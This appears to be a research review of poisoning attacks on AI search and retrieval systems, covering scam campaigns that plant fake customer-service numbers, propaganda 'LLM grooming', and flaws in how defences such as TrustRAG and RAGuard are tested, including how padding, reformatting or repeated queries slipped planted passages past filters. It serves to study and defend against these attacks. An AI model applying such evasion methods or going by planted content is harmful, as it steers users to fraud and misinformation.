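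Peer-reviewed papers then cited the fake studies, which gave the disease apparent support from scientific journals. As with the "Brazilian aardvark", the later sources added no evidence. One journal retracted a paper after Nature asked about it, but a retraction removes the false support only if the search tool detects it.

### Organised campaigns

Criminals use the same weaknesses to reach people who want to call a bank or an airline. In September 2026, researchers at Vigilance Security described a campaign they called Dark Sourcery, which spreads fake customer-service numbers, email addresses and login pages. It had targeted 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa and Chase, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*. People who called some of the numbers reached a convincing call centre that charged far more than the official rates.

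The campaign attacks both authority and corroboration. Its operators place posts on government and university sites, and repeat the same details in forums, reviews and social media. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* reports the researchers' view that mixing source types makes the manipulation more effective. Counting domains would yield several separate sources, some of which would have official endings if the domains were also scored. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* puts the number of pages in the tens of thousands.

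Unlike the quiet-street deduction, an airline's telephone number has an authoritative source, its own website. A system could look there first and ignore every other page. The campaign can succeed only when a tool doesn't do this, or when the official site makes the number hard to find. The researchers have documented fake numbers in AI answers, but their count of brands comes from their own detection system and doesn't show how often users receive a false number.

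Other reports describe similar schemes:

- In December 2025, the security company Aurascape reported scammers' telephone numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, according to Gizmodo.
- In April 2026, Microsoft found that chatbots had directed people looking for free software to sites that installed malware. Help Net Security's *AI chatbot recommendations lure users to cryptojacking malware sites* (2026) says the operation used more than 150 domains. Microsoft inferred the chatbots' role partly from traffic records.
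- In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver said that fake shops were appearing in AI-generated answers, according to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026).

Political campaigns raise the question of whether an attacker can succeed through volume alone. One theory holds that networks such as Pravda, a large group of pro-Kremlin news sites, publish in bulk to influence chatbots, a tactic known as LLM grooming. NewsGuard found that leading chatbots regularly repeat stories from state propaganda networks, which is consistent with this theory but doesn't show that volume was the cause.

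Guerra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alyukov and colleagues that reached a different conclusion. It attributed chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids rather than a flood of disinformation on the web. The two explanations can overlap, since a network that publishes on a very wide range of subjects will fill many voids by chance, but they suggest different remedies. If voids are the main problem, reliable publishers can help by covering the false claims themselves, while removing duplicate articles would do little.

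Publishing a correction does not always stop chatbots from repeating false claims. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. The chatbots gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims.

### What the results suggest about hidden checks

AI companies publish little about how their products choose sources, so outsiders have to infer it from the answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonar Pro all gave answers based on a claim that appeared on only one page, usually without a warning, so none of them can have required two independent sources for every claim. They may require them for some kinds of question that Guerra and colleagues avoided for safety reasons, such as which drug to take.

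The evidence on authority is harder to interpret. Tools clearly cite some sites more than others, but this could be due to a trust score, search rank or how often their crawlers visit. Ownership also seems to play a part. Doubao took 26% of its citations from sites owned by its parent company, ByteDance, about 13 times the share in the other tools. How often a tool cites a site is therefore a poor guide to the site's reliability.

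The preference seems to apply to whole sites, so even new posts by unknown users benefit from it. An authority check that scored the author or account separately would give such posts less credit. It would work less well against the marketing firm's accounts, which already had a history.

A tool's performance in one test is also a poor guide to its performance in another. In NPR's test, ChatGPT often cited the political network and Gemini never did. Yet in another test, Gemini was the most vulnerable of three tools to pages planted on an established site. NPR asked about real candidates, who were also covered on other pages, so Gemini may have had better sources to choose from.

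### How companies responded

Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten companies or services they had tested, and six acknowledged the report, including the providers of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI.

The Dark Sourcery researchers had less success. Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was outside the scope of its programme that rewards reports of security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because its model's answers vary from one query to the next. This variation does make the attacks harder to measure, so Guerra and colleagues repeated their questions daily until at least 80% of the outcomes matched those of the previous day. But a scam number that appears in only one answer in ten will still reach many people. Most of the impersonated companies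 that the researchers contacted also declined responsibility, because nobody had broken into their systems.

On 15 May 2026, Google changed the introduction to its spam policies so that its definition of spam includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to PPC Land (2026), the update clarified the reach of existing rules and added no new ones. Its effect therefore depends on whether Google detects more of the offending pages, and a planted page is difficult to detect when it looks like ordinary writing on an obscure subject.

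A fair test of the policy would plant similar harmless pages before and after the change and compare the results. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments in March and April, so these could serve as the "before" half. But their paper refers only to "Google AI", and Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* points out that the paper doesn't specify which Google product they tested. The Dark Sourcery report shows that manipulation continued after May, but not whether it became more or less common.

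Removing a planted page doesn't immediately end its influence. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days, and some tools were still citing them four days later. Dark Sourcery found that copies in web archives went on supplying fake numbers after site owners had taken down the originals. The operator of a private collection can hide a withdrawn document and every passage taken from it. On the open web, the publisher controls the page, other people may hold copies, and the AI company controls only its own index.

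## How defences are tested and where the tests mislead

Researchers who design defences publish the details, unlike the companies behind commercial search tools, and often report tests in which the defence stops nearly every attack. Many of these tests make the defence look more effective than it would be in use.

### A clue in the planted passages

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (October 2026), Pushkal Kumar and Arvin Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning. At least eight used planted passages that contained the target question word for word. The practice comes from PoisonedRAG, whose released code starts every planted passage with the question to help the retriever select that passage. Genuine documents rarely contain a user's exact question, so a filter can recognise these planted passages without assessing their claims.

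Five other evaluations contained a different clue that could identify the planted passages. Some repeated a fragment of text up to ten times. In one, the planted passages were 119–162 words long and the genuine ones all had 100, so counting words would have separated them almost perfectly. Two evaluations used planted passages that did not include the question, and the other six published too little detail to tell. Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence used.

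Kumar and Sahaym measured how much the question matters by deleting it, and nothing else, from the start of PoisonedRAG's original passages for Natural Questions. The table shows the percentage of planted passages that each filter missed.

| Filter | With the question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the exact question | 0.0 | 88.2 |
| RAGuard | 19.1 | 76.3 |
| RAGDefender | 4.5 | 17.2 |
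| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0 | 7.0 |

RAGuard flags a passage if one half is much easier for a small language model to predict than the other, or if the passage's similarity to the question is unusual. When the planted passages contained the question, RAGuard did worse than a program that only searched for the exact question, which also flagged fewer genuine passages (2.5% against 6.5%). When the question was deleted, the retriever still returned 93% of the planted passages. The collection had only about 24,000 documents, though, and the retriever would probably have returned fewer planted passages if they had competed with more genuine ones.

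RAGDefender and TrustRAG held up better because they look for passages that resemble one another, as PoisonedRAG's five passages per question still did. But TrustRAG's success was partly misleading, because a filter that deleted everything would have looked just as good on many of the questions. When Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code on the top five results, all five were planted for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG returned no passages for 84.

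### Ranking well and deciding badly

Many filters give each passage a suspicion score and remove those above a fixed threshold. Researchers often summarise the scores with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, which determines which passages the filter removes.

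The table uses invented scores and a threshold of 0.5 to show how the two can come apart.

| Poison | Five genuine passages | Five poisoned passages | AUROC | Poison missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.12 | 0.91, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 of 5 |
| Altered | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.12 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.96 | 5 of 5 |

The five poisoned and five genuine passages form 25 pairs. After the alteration, the poisoned passage still scores higher in 24 of them, but all five poisoned passages fall below the threshold and reach the model. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 would catch all five but also block one genuine passage. The operator can't know to choose that threshold without examples of the altered passages.

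Kumar and Sahaym observed this failure in their own filter, a small neural network trained to score passages. In a collection of medical abstracts, the planted passages had a median length of 42 words, shorter than almost all the abstracts. The researchers padded them to a normal length with genuine sentences whose words they had shuffled. The filter's AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, but the share of planted passages it missed at its original threshold rose from 0% to 98.6%. Even with a new threshold that flagged 5% of genuine passages, it missed 32.1% of the planted ones.

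The filter had learned to associate short passages with poisoning, so it treated normal length as a sign that a passage was genuine. With length removed from its inputs, it missed only 2.6% of the padded poisoned passages. A different type of model missed none with the original inputs, so the problem was specific to this filter.

No threshold can help when a filter's scores fail to separate poisoned passages from genuine ones. In their hardest test on Natural Questions, the researchers edited genuine passages so that only the targeted fact changed, and matched their length to the rest of the collection. The filter's AUROC dropped to 0.518, close to guessing, and it missed 94.8% of the poisoned passages. This test most resembles the tax example, where the planted text differs from a genuine page only in giving $15,500.

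Kumar and Sahaym don't recommend their filter. They report that an attacker who could query it up to 500 times per document got 97.7% of poisoned documents past it. They also tried to predict which tests would be too easy, using the share of planted passages that contain the question and the share whose length is normal for the collection. The prediction fitted all four of their collections, but four is too few to establish a rule. It was wrong about the direction of the effect in 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence. Researchers can therefore use it to flag tests that may be too easy, but not to identify which filter will fail.

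Most of the poisoned passages came from templates, the main comparisons used only 40 questions per collection, and seven of the defences were re-implemented for the tests. An error in an earlier draft made one of these re-implementations block most genuine documents. The most reliable results are therefore those for PoisonedRAG's original passages and for the released code of TrustRAG and RAGDefender.

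### What false alarms cost

The next table gives the false-positive rates that Kumar and Sahaym measured with the question left in the planted passages, averaged over the four collections. The last column gives the expected loss if all ten retrieved passages are genuine and the rate stays the same.

| Filter | Genuine passages removed (%) | Poisoned passages missed (%) | Genuine passages lost out of ten |
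|---|---|---|---|
| NLI consistency | 42.0 | 92.2 | 4.2 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 24.4 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| RAGuard | 9.8 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| RAGDefender | 5.7 | 11.6 | 0.6 |
| Near-duplicate removal | 3.9 | 57.6 | 0.4 |
| Text predictability (GPT-2) | 0.3 | 65.3 | 0.0 |

The NLI filter removes passages that contradict the largest consistent group. At its average rates, it would leave about 3.5 of the six honest passages in the tax example and 3.7 of the four planted ones, turning an honest majority into a slight minority. The filter probably misses so many planted passages partly because each question had five of them, which could form the largest consistent group.

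This filter follows ReliabilityRAG's design, but it appears to compare whole passages, while ReliabilityRAG compares short answers that a language model extracts from them. The 42% is therefore a poor guide to how well ReliabilityRAG works, since ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all the undefended system's accuracy in its own tests. The figure is more relevant to an operator who wants to save money by not extracting the short answers.

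An average can also hide large differences between subjects. TrustRAG's first stage removed only 1.4% of genuine medical passages but 66.5% of genuine financial ones. An operator who tested it only on medical questions would not discover how many genuine financial passages it removes.

Even when attacks are rare, a filter that wrongly removes a small share of genuine passages can discard many of them. A service that answers 10,000 questions a day from ten passages each handles 100,000 passages. At RAGDefender's average false-removal rate of 5.7%, it would lose 5,700 genuine passages on a day with no attacks. The true number could be higher or lower, because the researchers measured this rate on lists that contained poisoned passages, and a filter that compares passages with one another may behave differently on a clean list.

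### A benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences

The benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues includes such clean lists. Seven of its attacks are meant to produce a chosen false answer, and six are meant to make the system refuse to answer. The researchers used 100 target questions from each of five question sets, retrieved five passages per question, and had GPT-4o-mini write and judge the answers. The table shows attack success rates (in percent) on Natural Questions for PoisonedRAG and for a version of CorruptRAG that a language model had reworded to read like ordinary reference text.

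| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 88 |
| Rewording the user's question | 62 | 83 |
| InstructRAG (model explains how the passages support its answer) | 57 | 62 |
| AstuteRAG (model combines the passages with its own knowledge) | 58 | 69 |
| RobustRAG | 31 | 26 |
| Text predictability filter | 60 | 89 |
| Filter for unusually long embedding vectors | 61 | 89 |
| TrustRAG | 5 | 4 |

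Only TrustRAG and RobustRAG gave much protection. On this question set, the seven attacks that aimed at a false answer succeeded 3–6% of the time against TrustRAG and 23–31% of the time against RobustRAG. TrustRAG answered 68–72% of the questions correctly under these attacks, compared with 82% for an undefended system that was not under attack.

The researchers then added five or 30 correct texts about each question to the collection, which changed the assessment of TrustRAG. All figures are percentages, and the accuracy columns show results under the PoisonedRAG attack.

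| Correct texts added per question | PoisonedRAG success, no defence | CorruptRAG success, no defence | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy with TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 88 | 27 | 68 |
| 5 | 11 | 50 | 65 | 71 |
| 30 | 3 | 20 | 89 | 73 |

With 30 correct texts, TrustRAG lowered accuracy by 16 points and left PoisonedRAG's success rate unchanged at 3%. This happened because TrustRAG often deleted all five passages even when every one was genuine, as recorded in the logs. With five added texts per question, it removed 78–100% of the genuine passages, depending on the attack, including all of them in attacks whose poison never reached the top five. TrustRAG's accuracy hardly changed as the collection improved, which suggests that the model was mostly answering from its training.

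GPT-4o-mini wrote the added texts, and Zhang and colleagues put the target question at the start of each one, as PoisonedRAG does with its poisoned texts. The added texts therefore ranked higher and resembled one another more than independent web pages would. The test probably overstates both how well a larger collection protects an undefended system and how often TrustRAG would delete honest passages that agree with one another.

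### What a sound test of a corroboration check needs

Tests of a corroboration check should include several planted documents that support the same claim. Dahal and Xiong showed that the number matters when they tested detectors that look for unusual gaps or spread in the retrieval scores. They set the thresholds to flag 1% of clean result lists. With one planted passage per question, Llama 3 8B's answer contained the attacker's string on 60 of 100 HotPotQA questions, and the detectors flagged 59 of those 60 cases. With five, the string appeared in 96 answers, and the detectors flagged none of them. A single planted passage probably stands out from the genuine ones, but that contrast disappears when planted passages fill the list.

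Tests should also include an attacker who knows how the defence works. *TriShieldRAG* reports such a test for a defence that screens documents at ingestion, ranks retrieved passages by trust and takes a vote among three language models from different companies. When the attacker didn't know about the defence, it cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. An attacker who knew about the screening changed only the documents' formatting, including the question at the start, and got all 500 documents past it. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it.

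The vote among the three models couldn't make up for the failed screening because all three read the same poisoned passages. Their agreement reached 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a test where the attack succeeded almost every time. The designers had expected the defence to work as long as fewer than half the passages were planted, but the measured limits in three collections were 21%, 25% and 56%. A test should therefore vary the number of planted passages instead of assuming a limit.

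The clean documents in a test should include honest disagreement and legitimate updates. Kumar and Sahaym planned a test with legitimate updates but dropped it for lack of computing power. The tax question could supply such cases.

| Ten retrieved passages | Correct answer | Mistake the case would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law changed: ten honest passages give $15,000 | $15,000 | Deleting passages because they agree |
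| Before the change: six honest passages give $15,000, four planted ones give $15,500 | $15,000 | Accepting forged agreement |
| After the change: three honest passages give $15,750, three outdated ones give $15,000, four planted ones give $15,500 | $15,750 | Letting the largest group win when honest passages disagree |
| After the change: one IRS notice gives $15,750, nine outdated passages give $15,000 | $15,750 | Rejecting a genuine update |
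| Before the change: one planted notice gives $15,500, nine honest passages give $15,000 | $15,000 | Accepting a false update |

In each of the last two cases, one passage gives a new figure and nine give the old one. A check that only counts agreeing passages will choose the same figure in both cases, so it can be right in at most one. To get both right, the system needs evidence about who published the notice. If a test leaves out either case, a rule that always accepts the new figure or always rejects it could get a perfect score.

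Tests should use current models for both the system and the attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG's success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 62% to 84% when the stronger GPT-4.1 wrote the planted passages. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested newer systems, including GPT-5.5, but with one planted document per question and an attacker who didn't know which defence was in use. Their results don't show how well current models withstand collusion between planted documents or an attack designed around the defence.

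Tests need to count refusals separately. In the building-regulations test by He, every combination of defences that included the NLI check met the target for attack success, but only by refusing 69–80% of the poisoned questions. Readers would see this immediately if the results were sorted into Lee and Kim's four outcome categories.

Researchers should also ask each question four times, covering every combination of with or without the attack and with or without the defence. Dahal and Xiong did this and found that a defence can cause failures as well as prevent them. On HotPotQA with one planted passage, TrustRAG removed the attacker's string from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read those answers and confirmed 16 of the preventions and six of the new failures. In most of the other new cases, the model had mentioned the false answer only to question or reject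 it. A simple instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35% to 61%.

Using a language model as the judge avoids some of the errors of string matching, but in a separate test without poison, GPT-4o-mini could not decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers were correct. Dahal and Xiong therefore could not say how much the defence reduced accuracy. Human reviewers would have to judge such answers before anyone could claim that a defence preserves accuracy.

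Tests also need enough questions to detect rare failures. At least 11 of the 21 evaluations in Kumar and Sahaym's survey used 100 target questions per collection. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%, or 300 false answers per 10,000 targeted questions.
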